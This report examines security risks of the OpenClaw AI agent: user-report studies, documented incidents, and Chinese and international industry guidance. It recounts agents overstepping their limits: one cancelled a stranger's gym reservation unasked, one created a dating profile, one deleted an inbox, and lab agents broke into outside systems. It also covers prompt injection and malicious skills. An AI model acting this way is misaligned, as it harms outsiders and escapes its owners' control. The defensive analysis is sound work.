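CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* says that people tend to install the agent outside the usual channels for company software. Admin By Request, citing the security company Bitdefender on enterprise use, argues that the risk extends beyond developers experimenting at home.

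VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike's sensors detected more than 1,800 AI applications on customers' machines, with around 160 million instances in total. These applications range from ChatGPT to OpenClaw, and the article doesn't say how many of the instances were OpenClaw.

Cruz tried to gauge workplace use by matching exposed addresses to the organisations that own them. Technology companies owned the most, largely because the sector includes cloud providers that rent servers to others. Some instances were on networks belonging to healthcare, finance, government and insurance organisations. Cruz treats these as a sign that OpenClaw may already be running inside corporate networks. The matches don't show whether an organisation had approved the installation or whether the agent could reach anything important.

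A company that scans only its own addresses can also miss installations that put its data at risk. CyberDesserts gives the example of an employee who runs the agent on a personal cloud account but connects it to work email or files. Neither the company's scanners nor its security software can monitor that machine.

Nearly everyone who reports on workplace use of OpenClaw sells a way to detect or control it. In its article, CrowdStrike shows customers how to find OpenClaw with its own product. Sophos has searched its customers' systems for installations and offers a rule that blocks them. QiAnXin released a monitoring tool, the "Lobster Safety Companion", on the same day as its count of exposed instances ("lobster" is a Chinese nickname for OpenClaw). SecurityScorecard invites readers to ask about custom intelligence feeds.

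These companies have good reason to emphasise the danger, but they are also among the few with sensors on enough machines to observe it. Their evidence is strongest where they describe a method that others could repeat, as Cruz does for the internet scans. Outsiders can't repeat a count from customer telemetry, because only the vendor has the data.

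## What users reported and which incidents are documented

OpenClaw users' online posts are public, unlike security companies' telemetry. Akhond and colleagues, who reconstructed how a secret could leak from a configuration file, took that example from a large collection of user reports. They gathered posts from 13 Reddit forums about OpenClaw and related topics, and issues from the project's GitHub page, where people report faults to the maintainers.

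### How the York study selected its reports

The Reddit collection had more than 25,000 posts from January to July 2026, or 175,984 entries including comments. This was too much to read by hand, so the researchers had two language models, GPT-OSS:20B and Qwen-3:32B, search the posts for security concerns. They told the models to keep doubtful cases, because no one would check the posts that the models rejected. Both models flagged 1,218 of the posts. The researchers read them all and kept 162 that described a concrete concern about OpenClaw. On GitHub, they started with 358 issues labelled as security-related and kept 180.

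Two annotators judged each item separately, and a third person settled any differences. The two agreed exactly on 96.6% of the posts, issues and suggested remedies in the final collection. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.875 to 0.920. These figures are high, but they cover only the items the researchers kept, so they don't show how often the annotators disagreed about what to leave out.

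The researchers also read 200 posts that both models had rejected and found no security concerns. With a sample of that size, however, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the roughly 24,000 posts the filter removed would include about 360 relevant ones, more than twice as many as the study found. Akhond and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds.

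### What the reports describe

The researchers matched each report to the standard categories of software weakness (CWEs). This produced 521 weakness instances of 59 types, which they sorted into eight groups.

| Group | Instances | Share | What the reports typically describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Open control pages, weak logins, agents acting beyond their permissions |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Keys, chats or files appearing in replies, logs or dashboards |
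| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Hostile text influencing the model, or code that fails to check its input |
| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Skills, plugins or installers running unsafe code with the agent's rights |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected passwords and keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Services open to the internet, or software contacting addresses it shouldn't |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Repeated actions that use up money or computing time |
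| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs, alerts or approval steps |

An instance means that a report contains evidence of a weakness, not that an incident occurred. The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses. One report can produce several instances. For example, one post complained of an open Gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and missing logs, and each complaint counted separately. Reddit posts averaged two instances each and GitHub issues barely more than one, so the combined percentages reflect Reddit more than GitHub.

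The posts counted as security reports also mix first-hand experience with hearsay. One user described an agent that got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Another post warned of "900+ exposed Clawdbot gateways", a figure that presumably came from someone's internet scan.

The researchers then looked for advice in the 1,787 comments on the Reddit posts. A language model flagged 462 comments, and the annotators kept 315 that recommended something specific. These contained 543 suggestions, which the researchers grouped into seven strategies:

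- access control and least privilege (27%), such as giving the agent a GitHub token that can only propose changes
- isolation (17%), for instance in a virtual machine or a container that can't alter the owner's files
- monitoring and auditing (14%)
- vetting skills and plugins (12%), or writing one's own
- managing passwords and keys (10%)
- human approval of risky actions (10%)
- restricting network access (10%)

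The advice is sensible and close to what security researchers recommend. The percentages show how often people suggested each measure, not how well it works or how many owners use it. Akhond and colleagues interpret the repetition as a sign that users are compensating for safeguards missing from the software, and they want developers to turn these controls on by default.

### Why the reports can't give an incident rate

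Of the 25,000 Reddit posts, 162 (about 0.6%) raise a security concern. This is not an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the number of installations over some period. Neither number can be determined from Reddit posts. Ten people may post about the same event, while thousands of owners whose agents work properly post nothing.

Self-selection can also hide incidents. A skill that steals passwords works best when the victim doesn't notice, and companies seldom describe their breaches on Reddit. Akhond and colleagues warn that public sources may overrepresent visible failures and omit private disclosures and silent failures.

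The same bias affects the mix of problems. Suppose 100 owners lose files and another 100 have a key stolen. If 50 of the first group write about it but only five of the second do, Reddit will show ten times as many reports of lost files as of stolen keys. The study's percentages therefore reflect what people noticed and chose to report. They are good evidence that each kind of problem occurs, but only weakly indicate which is most common.

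### The gym booking

The best-documented incident involves Andrew Bird, an Australian technology professional. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he describes building a bot on Claude Opus 4.6 because he was tired of competing for newly opened places in popular gym classes.

The agent, which ran on OpenClaw, booked Bird into classes months beyond the site's normal limit. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he then asked it to move him up a waitlist. The agent found that the booking system let members cancel each other's reservations, and it tried this on the person at the top of the list. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), it told Bird that the cancellation "actually went through" and that he had moved from fourth place to third. It later told him that it couldn't put the other member back.

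The harm was small, but it fell on a stranger who had no say in it. The agent needed only enough access to act for Bird in the booking system, so keeping it out of his private files would not have prevented the harm. The booking software had ordinary flaws in how it enforced its rules, but no one had told the agent to look for them or to test one on a real person.

The evidence comes mainly from Bird. His article says that the agent could cancel other people's reservations, but doesn't mention that it had done so. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation published a fuller account on 10 August 2026, based on chat logs and screenshots that Bird supplied.

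Aikido Security later built a mock booking site with the same flaws and ran the same model on an April version of OpenClaw. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed the booking limit in nine of ten runs, and in two it cancelled another member's confirmed booking before stopping itself.

This makes Bird's account more believable, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary request to book a class would end this way. All ten opening prompts told the agent to examine the site's inner workings, and several mentioned the booking limit. Aikido published no comparison runs with an ordinary request. There were also only ten runs, and two cancellations in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

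Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour before it released the model. The Hacker News notes that the company's safety report recorded an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to affect the release decision.

### A dating profile, an inbox and unwanted messages

In February 2026 the Straits Times and the Taipei Times reported the case of Jack Luo, a computer science student who had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as the social network Moltbook. He later found that the agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches.

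Luo said that he had not explicitly directed this and that the profile did not reflect him authentically. The agent could do it because it was free to join outside services in his name. This harmed his control over how he appeared to other people, who may have thought he had chosen to join.

The news agency AFP examined prominent MoltMatch profiles and found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. A person could have chosen the photographs as easily as an agent, and either way she lost control over how they were used.

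Reports of other cases give less detail. Akhond and colleagues cite a Times of India report in which a director at Meta said that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her entire inbox. She shared screenshots of her conversation with it. The agent could do this because it had permission to delete mail.

The same researchers quote a Reddit user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and said it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The user did not mention connecting Instagram, but a browser already logged in to the site would have given the agent access. Nobody has publicly confirmed this account, and it doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood a request, the user had set it up badly, or somebody else was directing it.

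### Attack, misconfiguration or error

The gym booking was mainly the agent's own error. Bird wanted a better place on the list, and the agent chose a method he had not approved. The deleted inbox and the task that the agent repeated all night appear to be errors of the same kind. No attacker appears in any of these accounts.

Luo's dating profile resulted partly from how he configured the agent. He had given it a broad task and let it join services, so the settings allowed it to sign up for a dating service. But few people would take "explore" to include looking for a partner. Either a narrower setup or better judgment by the agent would have prevented the result.

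Exposed control pages are a clearer case of misconfiguration. In January, the researcher could read stored credentials through such pages because their owners had left them open. Misconfiguration like this can also enable an attack, since a criminal could have used the same opening.

Malicious skills are outside attacks, even though the owner installs them. Akhond and colleagues quote a Reddit user who says that "real devs" installed something that quietly took their cloud credentials and login keys. This account fits the pattern of the ClawHub campaigns, but the victims are anonymous.

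Most of the cases with named people involve errors by the agent, although much of the security research concerns attackers. This doesn't mean attacks are rarer, because victims may not notice them. A person whose agent creates a dating profile can find it, recognise what happened and tell a reporter, but someone whose key leaked may see only an unexplained charge months later.

The three causes also leave out the gym's booking software, which Bird didn't configure and the agent didn't write. The cancellation would have failed if the software had checked whose reservation it was. Incidents that affect outsiders often depend on a third party's weakness as well as on the agent.

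### How incident databases classify the cases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. It labels an event an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm is plausible but has not happened. AI generates the summary of each event and the explanation of its label, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views.

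OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) classifies the gym booking as an incident. That label is reasonable, since somebody lost a place. The explanation is less convincing, because it first says misuse "can indirectly" cause the harm and then calls the harm a direct result. It also counts the loss of fair access to gym classes as harm to a community.

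The OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* contradicts itself on whether OpenClaw has caused harm. According to its summary, the agent has caused multiple incidents in China, including data leaks, fraud and attackers taking control of systems. The explanation below the summary says that no specific harm has yet been reported, and so labels the event a hazard.

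The OECD gave the opposite label, "incident", to a similar collection of warnings, *Global Security Risks and Attacks Linked to OpenClaw AI Agent*. Its explanation is that malicious plugins and other attacks have led or are leading to real harm, but the entry includes no victim, date or amount lost. The difference between the two labels may therefore reflect the wording of the news articles more than any difference in what happened.

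The AI Incident Database, a separate project, describes the gym booking more cautiously. Its entry, *Incident 1642*, has a named editor, marks the parties' roles as alleged, and uses "reportedly" for the central claims. It dates the event to 30 April 2026, more than three months before the news coverage, and lists Bird's article and the broadcaster's report under one incident number.

Grouping reports this way avoids counting one event several times. Within days of the broadcast, the gym booking had appeared in Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, in AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026) and in a notice from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), which cited the broadcaster. These all describe a single incident involving one stranger and one lost place on a waitlist.

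### Ordinary flaws and dramatic scenarios

In September 2026 CSO, a trade publication for security managers, used the gym booking to argue that companies worry about the wrong threats. According to ClawBeat's AI-generated digest, *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026), CSO advised companies to prepare for agents that exploit common flaws before preparing for AI that escapes from a test environment. It reasoned that an agent can do damage without a new kind of attack, because the world has hundreds of millions of insecure connection points between programs.

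In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer called the security concerns about OpenClaw "pretty classic" and gave misconfigured permissions as an example. Access problems are also the largest group in the York study.

However, the York figures are weaker support than they seem. The researchers sorted every report into categories of ordinary software weakness, so every report was bound to look like one. The groups they treat as routine security (secrets, network, resources and monitoring) make up only 18% of the instances, while the harder ones (access, injection and execution) make up 64%.

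The dramatic scenarios have also begun to happen to real organisations, though the agents involved were AI companies' own and not OpenClaw installations. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents spent weeks exploiting the company's testing infrastructure, left messages for one another, and then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In July, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during a security test. About two weeks after the CSO article, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026).

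Ordinary flaws and dramatic behaviour are also hard to separate. The flaw in the gym's software was mundane, but the agent looked for a way round a limit and tested it on a stranger without being told to. That persistence makes escapes from test environments worrying. An ordinary mistake also contributed to Anthropic's case, where a misconfiguration had left a supposedly sealed test connected to the internet.

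CSO's order of priorities is right for most companies and for people who run OpenClaw. A company can fix a missing permission check in its booking system, but it has no control over how OpenAI contains its models. The fix would also protect the company against a more capable agent that tried to use the same gap. CSO's argument is incomplete as a judgment about which danger is greater overall, because a rare event can matter more if it does enough damage.

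ClawBeat concludes that OpenClaw developers should shift their attention from the agent's guardrails to the outside systems it uses. That would leave owners dependent on every website being secure. Bird couldn't repair the gym's software, and the next site his agent visits may have a different flaw. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other people. If Bird's agent had needed his approval before cancelling a reservation, he could have stopped the cancellation without knowing about the flaw.

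## What Chinese industry bodies told their members

Between 10 and 22 March 2026, Chinese government bodies and industry associations published six documents about OpenClaw's risks. AIIA and NIFA wrote for companies in their own fields, and both took much of their material from government notices.

| Date | Issuer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The national emergency response team for computer networks | Risk alert |
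| 11 March | The industry ministry's vulnerability platform | "Six dos and six don'ts" |
| 12 March | AIIA | Notice with an offer of services to members |
| 13 March | The national notification centre for network security, under the Ministry of Public Security | Warning |
| 15 March | NIFA | Risk alert for internet finance |
| 22 March | The emergency response team and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Guidelines for safe use |

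OpenClaw was spreading quickly at the time, partly with public money. Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, report that a development zone in Hefei offered OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) in computing vouchers, and that a district of Shenzhen offered subsidies of up to 4 million yuan. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), Tencent launched a set of OpenClaw products on 10 March, the day the emergency response team issued its alert.

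### The government notices of 10 and 11 March

The emergency response team works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (Trivium China, *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy*, 2026). In its alert, reported by China Daily, the team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that attackers who found a way in could easily take full control. The default settings place few limits on an agent once an order gets through.

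The team warned that hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent reveal keys, that the agent could misread a request and delete important emails, that malicious plugins could steal passwords, and that attackers could exploit publicly known flaws. It advised owners to tighten network controls, check where plugins come from and install security updates.

The industry ministry's vulnerability platform followed a day later with more practical advice. It worked with agent providers, security companies and operators of other vulnerability platforms, according to *China issues new safety rules for OpenClaw*, and considered four uses: office work, IT operations, personal assistance and financial trading. Tradedaas' *Urgent Alert* gives the advice in English, as six pairs:

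- Install the latest official version, and avoid old versions and copies from third parties.
- Check regularly whether the agent is reachable from the internet, and don't expose it directly.
- Grant only the permissions a task needs, and don't run the agent from an administrator account.
- Review a skill's code before installing it, and avoid skills that download archives, run scripts or ask for a password.
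- Use web filters and logs to guard against browser hijacking, and stay away from unverified sites and links.
- Keep installing fixes, and never turn off detailed logging.

The warning about skills is the most useful of these because an owner can apply it without being able to read code. An owner who followed it would have avoided the 179 ClawHub skills that Cyera found downloading password-protected programs. The advice about suspicious websites is weaker because the agent chooses many pages itself, and hostile text can also arrive in an ordinary email.

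The ministry's document was advisory, despite the word "rules" in that headline and "strictly prohibited" in Tradedaas' version. Its official title, as given in AIIA's reference list, describes the contents as suggestions (*jianyi*).

### AIIA and its notice

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a channel between the Chinese state and the AI industry. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes industry alliances as platforms where local governments, academic institutions and companies collaborate. It adds that the state sometimes uses AIIA to "pick winners" by choosing which favoured companies receive subsidies.

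Officials are still closely involved in AIIA. Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of industry, chairs its strategic committee, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Participants in that February meeting included a current ministry official, the president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and an executive of COFCO, a state-owned food company. SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* reports that the next plenary, on 9 April, drew more than 300 participants, included a keynote speech by a ministry official, and made more joint work on standards possible.

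AIIA published its notice on OpenClaw on 12 March, the day after the ministry's suggestions. GMT8 Press' *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026) reported it the same day. Coinlive summarises the four services that AIIA offered its members:

- It would track the risks of OpenClaw and similar agents, and share warnings and good practice "where conditions permit".
- It would organise technical exchanges and training "as needed", with experts presenting solutions for different situations.
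- It would write a guide to managing the risks of deploying OpenClaw in companies, with a checklist for self-assessment.
- It would bring in security specialists to help members who had trouble assessing risks or dealing with them.

AIIA's offers of help placed no new duties on members. The guide was the only specific product that outsiders could later check for. AIIA attached conditions to the sharing of warnings and the training that let it decide how much of each to provide.

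### The notification centre's warning

On 13 March the notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many OpenClaw installations were directly exposed to the internet. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the centre found risks in the software's architecture, default settings, handling of vulnerabilities, plugins and control over the agent's behaviour. The centre said default configurations let any outside address connect, remote access needed no login, and keys and chat records might be stored in plain text.

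The claim about plain text is correct, but the other two do not match the official release. Its Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and most of the exposed installations that Cutler counted still required an access token.

The centre may have had modified or hosted copies in mind, or installations whose owners had changed the settings. Someone running the official release needs to check whether they have changed the settings to allow wider access, while a hosting company's customer needs to ask how the company configured its copy.

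### NIFA's reasoning about finance

NIFA published its alert on Sunday 15 March. Zhou (2026), in *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector*, calls it China's first warning about OpenClaw specific to finance. China's central bank backs the association, according to Du (2026), in *China Internet Finance Body Urges Caution on OpenClaw Use in Financial Sector*. GMT8 Press provides a full English translation of the alert in *China Internet Finance Association releases "Risk Warning on the Application Security…"*.

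NIFA's first concern was that an attacker who takes control of the device through a known flaw or a prompt injection could steal online banking passwords, payment keys and the credentials that let a program trade securities in a customer's name. Malicious skills could steal them too. Stolen trading credentials are especially dangerous because the attacker can log in from elsewhere and place orders that look like the customer's own.

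NIFA also raised the problem of liability. Some people were already using OpenClaw to watch share prices and test investment strategies, and an automated sequence could result in a transfer or purchase that nobody intended. NIFA argued that it is hard to determine who is responsible afterwards because AI can't fully explain its decisions. Better explanations would only partly solve this, because even if a complete log proved that the agent placed an order, the customer, the broker, the skill's author and the model's provider could still dispute who should bear the loss.

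NIFA warned that agents could access more data, and keep it longer, than the original purpose required. Data can remain in an agent's logs and notes, and others may be able to see what the agent sends to an external model. For example, if a loan officer asks the agent to summarise an applicant's credit file, parts of the file may remain in the agent's notes and the model provider's records long after the lender has made the decision it collected the file for. This would be a compliance problem even if nobody stole the data.

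Finally, NIFA warned about fraud that could exploit OpenClaw's popularity. Criminals might advertise "AI stock trading" and "guaranteed profits". They might also offer to install the agent or repair it remotely, which would give them control of the customer's device. Such fraud doesn't depend on a flaw in OpenClaw, and the victim may never receive a working copy. Many people wanted help with installation. A photograph in Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026) shows people queuing at Baidu's Beijing headquarters on 11 March to install it.

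### Advice or prohibition

Reports differ on how strong NIFA's warning was. An AI-generated digest beside that Caixin article says financial institutions "are urged to ban the tool". MLex's *China industry body warns of security, fraud risks from OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) says the alert urged consumers not to install OpenClaw on devices they use for financial services. Zhou writes that NIFA "advised" institutions not to install it on devices for core operations.

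The translated text supports Zhou. NIFA advised firms not to install OpenClaw on terminals that handle customer information, movements of funds, risk-control reviews or transactions. It was firmer about data, saying firms "should not" enter customers' financial information, trading records or credit files into the agent on any machine. It asked firms to bring agents under their existing security management and to train staff. It urged consumers to be extremely cautious and explained what to do if they installed the agent anyway, which would make no sense in a ban.

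The distinction matters in practice to some firms. Liao and Chen report that quantitative trading teams at some brokerages were trying OpenClaw for organising data, writing reports and automating research. A team that followed NIFA's advice could continue on a separate computer with public market data. The same advice could come close to a ban for a small online lender if every computer in its office handles customer information.

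NIFA's advice also carries some force because it can hold members to its standards, and a member that ignored the alert and then lost customers' money would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. But the alert includes no penalty, deadline or inspection. Stricter measures existed elsewhere. Bank employees told Liao and Chen that internal bank networks already restricted such tools, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* covers separate restrictions on state bodies.

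### The joint guidelines of 22 March

The emergency response team followed up on 22 March with guidelines issued jointly with the Cyberspace Security Association of China. The guidelines address ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers separately. MLex interprets this as a step from risk warnings towards broader governance in *China issues detailed AI agent OpenClaw guidance as regulators deepen intervention* (2026).

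Individual users should install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a container rather than on their everyday work computer. They should not give it administrator rights or use it to store or process private data. ChainCatcher's *The National Internet Emergency Center and others released the OpenClaw Security Usage…* adds that users should update it promptly. Cloud providers should assess and strengthen the security of the machines they rent out, build in security tools, and protect data and the supply chain.

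This advice is stricter than the ministry's of 11 March, which accepted that agents would handle real work and tried to limit their permissions. Taken literally, the rule on private data would stop people from using OpenClaw to sort their email, since almost any mailbox contains private data. The rule suits people who want to experiment with the agent, but those who want an assistant will probably ignore it. They may then pay less attention to the advice on isolation, which they could have followed.

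### AIIA's guide

AIIA published its guide in April 2026. Eight organisations wrote it: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Several of them have commercial reasons to want companies to adopt agents. The guide groups the risks into six technical areas and three managerial ones.

| Area | Main concerns |
|---|---|
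| Entry (technical) | Impostors and stolen access tokens; each added chat channel is another way in |
| Input (technical) | Prompt injection, poisoned search results and unlawful output |
| Control (technical) | Permissions that grow over time; a hijacked device that gives access to the internal network |
| Execution (technical) | Actions that depart from the user's intention, spread between agents or repeat endlessly |
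| Ecosystem (technical) | Flawed or malicious components, and data leaking through them |
| Operations (technical) | Gaps in logs and alerts that make an attack hard to detect or trace |
| Compliance (management) | Breaches of rules on personal data, data exports or the registration of models |
| Maintenance (management) | No continuous monitoring or capacity to respond to emergencies |
| Personnel (management) | Shared accounts, careless use and unauthorised high-level access |

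AIIA also links these areas to the four layers of OpenClaw's architecture. Only operations and maintenance applies to all four, so the inability to see what an agent is doing is the most widespread problem in AIIA's scheme. Less convincingly, AIIA links staff mistakes only to the message entry layer, although an employee who installs a bad skill or grants too much access creates a risk in the tools layer.

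This analysis leads to three principles. Operations should be trustworthy, meaning people can verify and control what the agent does. Permissions should be controllable, which covers least privilege, graded access and regular reviews. Risks should be traceable, with records of what happened and who was responsible.

The guide then turns the principles into a checklist of 52 items, 22 for users and 30 for providers. A user is a person or company that deploys and runs the agent. A provider is a company that supplies an OpenClaw product, technical support or hosting.

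Nearly half of the items concern deployment. The user should assess the task, choose between local, cloud and mixed hosting, and check the permissions the provider has set. The provider should keep high-risk tools off by default, block all skills and plugins except those on an approved list, and require human confirmation for risky operations. It should also give people with different levels of trust separate Gateways and credentials, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends.

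AIIA goes further than the academic threat analyses in its advice on the model itself. It says providers should check who supplies the model, which version it is, and whether it comes directly or through an intermediary. They should also be able to return quickly to an earlier version, which would help an owner whose agent starts behaving differently after the model changes.

While an agent is in use, people must approve actions such as transferring money, sending out sensitive data, and deleting or altering important files. Users are to review permissions monthly or quarterly and prepare an emergency plan. Providers are to announce updates clearly, offer a way to reverse them, and commit to deadlines for fixing flaws based on their severity.

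Providers must also promptly report flaws to the industry ministry's database for vulnerabilities in AI products, and tell their users. AIIA does not mention telling the OpenClaw maintainers. A provider can fix its own modified version, but only the maintainers can fix a flaw in the official code for everyone else.

AIIA says that users retiring an agent should export the records they need, cancel every key and account, test that the cancelled keys no longer work, and keep key logs for at least six months. Providers should stop all processes, delete cloud resources and supply evidence that they have done so. These steps deserve attention because internet scans kept finding old installations.

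The logs also create a risk, because AIIA wants them to include users' instructions, session records and tool calls. These may contain the same customer data that NIFA didn't want kept beyond its original purpose. The guide calls for encryption, restricted access and protection against tampering, which make the logs safer to keep but don't determine how much personal information they should contain.

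A company that downloads and installs the official release itself has no provider in AIIA's sense. The OpenClaw Foundation publishes the code but has no contract with the company, and AIIA has no authority over the foundation. In this case the guide doesn't assign the provider's 30 items to anyone. The company would have to handle the ones it can, including the allow-list, the sandbox and the logging.

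The guide is voluntary, and AIIA tells organisations to choose controls that suit their circumstances. Chinese regulation of agents became more specific later in the year, with a measure that Zhao (*China's new AI rules*) dates to July.

### The checklist in one company

A freight company with 60 employees, for example, might rent a hosted OpenClaw agent from a cloud provider to answer customers' emails, change delivery dates and addresses in the order database, and prepare refunds.

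The company first grades the task by risk. The agent will deal with outsiders and act automatically, so it poses more risk than an internal search tool. Its mistakes could range from a wrong delivery date, which is a nuisance, to a wrong refund, which costs money. The company also has to decide whether customers' addresses may leave its network. If they may not, it needs to run both the agent and the model itself rather than use a hosted agent.

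It then checks the provider's configuration. The agent needs to read orders and change two fields, so if its account can also open the payroll, the provider has granted too much access. The allow-list should contain the mail tool, the order tool and any reviewed skills. The agent should have its own login, since a shared one would make its actions look like an employee's.

Once the agent is running, an employee approves every refund. The company sets an alarm for unusual activity, such as the agent sending out more than 50 customer records in an hour. It also names someone who can stop the agent, disable its keys and isolate the machine, and who has practised doing this.

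When the contract ends, the company lists the keys for the model, the mailbox, the database and each chat channel. It cancels them, then tries each one to confirm it no longer works. The logs stay for at least six months, so if a customer disputes a refund in the fourth month, the company can find out who approved it. The provider deletes the servers and backups and hands over a record of the deletion.

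The company could do all this and still lose a shipment. AIIA's examples of actions that need approval don't include changing a delivery address, and the company might not think to add it. A forged email could then cause the agent to redirect a container to a thief, without touching money, important files or sensitive data. Under the checklist, the company defines its own high-risk actions, but it has to do so before it has seen how the agent behaves. It would be sensible to revise that list at each permissions review and include any action that is expensive to reverse.

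### How much evidence the warnings contained

The guide organises earlier warnings but adds almost no evidence. Its three references are the ministry's suggestions, the notification centre's warning and AIIA's own notice of 12 March. Its only data come from the model-access service OpenRouter and compare OpenClaw's activity with that of other agents. It describes no actual incident, test result or numbered vulnerability.

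NIFA also relied on others for the technical risks, naming the ministry's vulnerability platform and the emergency response team. It cited "relevant reports" of a rapid rise in financial fraud involving AI but didn't identify them. The reasoning about trading credentials, liability and retention is NIFA's own, and it is persuasive without incident data because a broker can already see that a stolen trading key would be dangerous.

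The government bodies were better placed to have evidence. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reports that the emergency response team cited existing cases of prompt injection, operating errors and malicious plugins, but Liao and Chen's account of the same alert describes the injections and errors as possible and only the malicious plugins as already found. Neither account identifies a victim or gives a date or number of cases. The alert's mix of real and possible events may explain why the OECD monitor's entry, dated the same day, contradicts itself about whether OpenClaw had caused harm.

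Liao and Chen describe one victim, whose credit card was nearly at its limit after repeated fraud. He had exposed his browser to the internet through remote desktop software while using OpenClaw to write code. But the story comes from a friend's social media post, not the alert, and the exposed remote desktop may have been enough to cause the theft without OpenClaw.

The notification centre's claims about exposed installations were the easiest to support with measurements. QiAnXin counted exposed instances on the day of the warning, though Cui mentions no figure from the centre itself. Companies that build and study agents helped the ministry's platform, so its suggestions may reflect unpublished experience.

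The same ministry platform's July alert about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was easier to check. Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) reports that the alert came from the platform's own monitoring. The platform alleged that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 sent information about users' location and identity to a remote server without consent. Users could look up their version, and researchers could test the allegation.

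Evidence from outside the warnings supports much of their advice and suggests an order of priority, which AIIA's checklist lacks. In tests by Niu and colleagues, changing the model did not stop malicious plugins, so a company with time for only a few of the 52 items should restrict plugins and skills before working on its log format.

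## How industry bodies in other countries monitor and publicise the risks

Three international bodies publish openly available technical guidance on agents: the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Other bodies serve a single sector, such as hospitals or water utilities, and share some of their warnings only with members.

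### The Cloud Security Alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance began responding to OpenClaw in February 2026, a month before AIIA's notice. It has produced a dedicated page, a briefing, tools for detecting installations and logging what agents do, and a hardening guide. In June it added a note on prompt injection.

A member company may not know that its employees use OpenClaw. Its security staff can learn the basics from the page and the briefing, and can use the detection tools to look for copies on the company's own computers, but not on an employee's private cloud account.

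The hardening guide is for companies that decide to allow the agent. Hardening means changing a program's settings and surroundings so that an attacker has fewer ways in and can do less damage. For example, the alliance advises keeping passwords in the operating system's protected store. The guide also refers to ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, so a security team that already uses ATLAS for planning can add OpenClaw to its existing plans.

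The logging tools are most useful after something has gone wrong. If a customer receives an email that nobody remembers sending, a good log can show what the agent had read and which instruction it was following. The company can rely on the log only if the agent cannot alter it. The June note concerns prompt injection, which remains a risk after all this work.

The alliance also held a panel in San Francisco on 25 March. Cloudflare's invitation, *What to do about OpenClaw, Moltbook and the Agentic Wild Kingdom* (2026), warned that OpenClaw was becoming "a new layer of shadow AI inside enterprises". Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without their company's approval.

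### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI started in July 2024 and has more than 45 partner organisations, including competitors such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. It publishes its work on GitHub, and anyone can join the technical discussions for free. In a review of its second year, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) welcomed OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance to its technical steering committee, so the three bodies' recommendations are not fully independent of one another.

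Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic and J.R. Rao of IBM presented the coalition's work at RSAC 2026, a security conference. In the written version, Srinivasan and Rao (2026) describe an employee who installs a personal agent at home over the weekend and brings it to work on Monday. The agent then runs on the laptop that holds the employee's company credentials and whose browser may already be logged in to company services.

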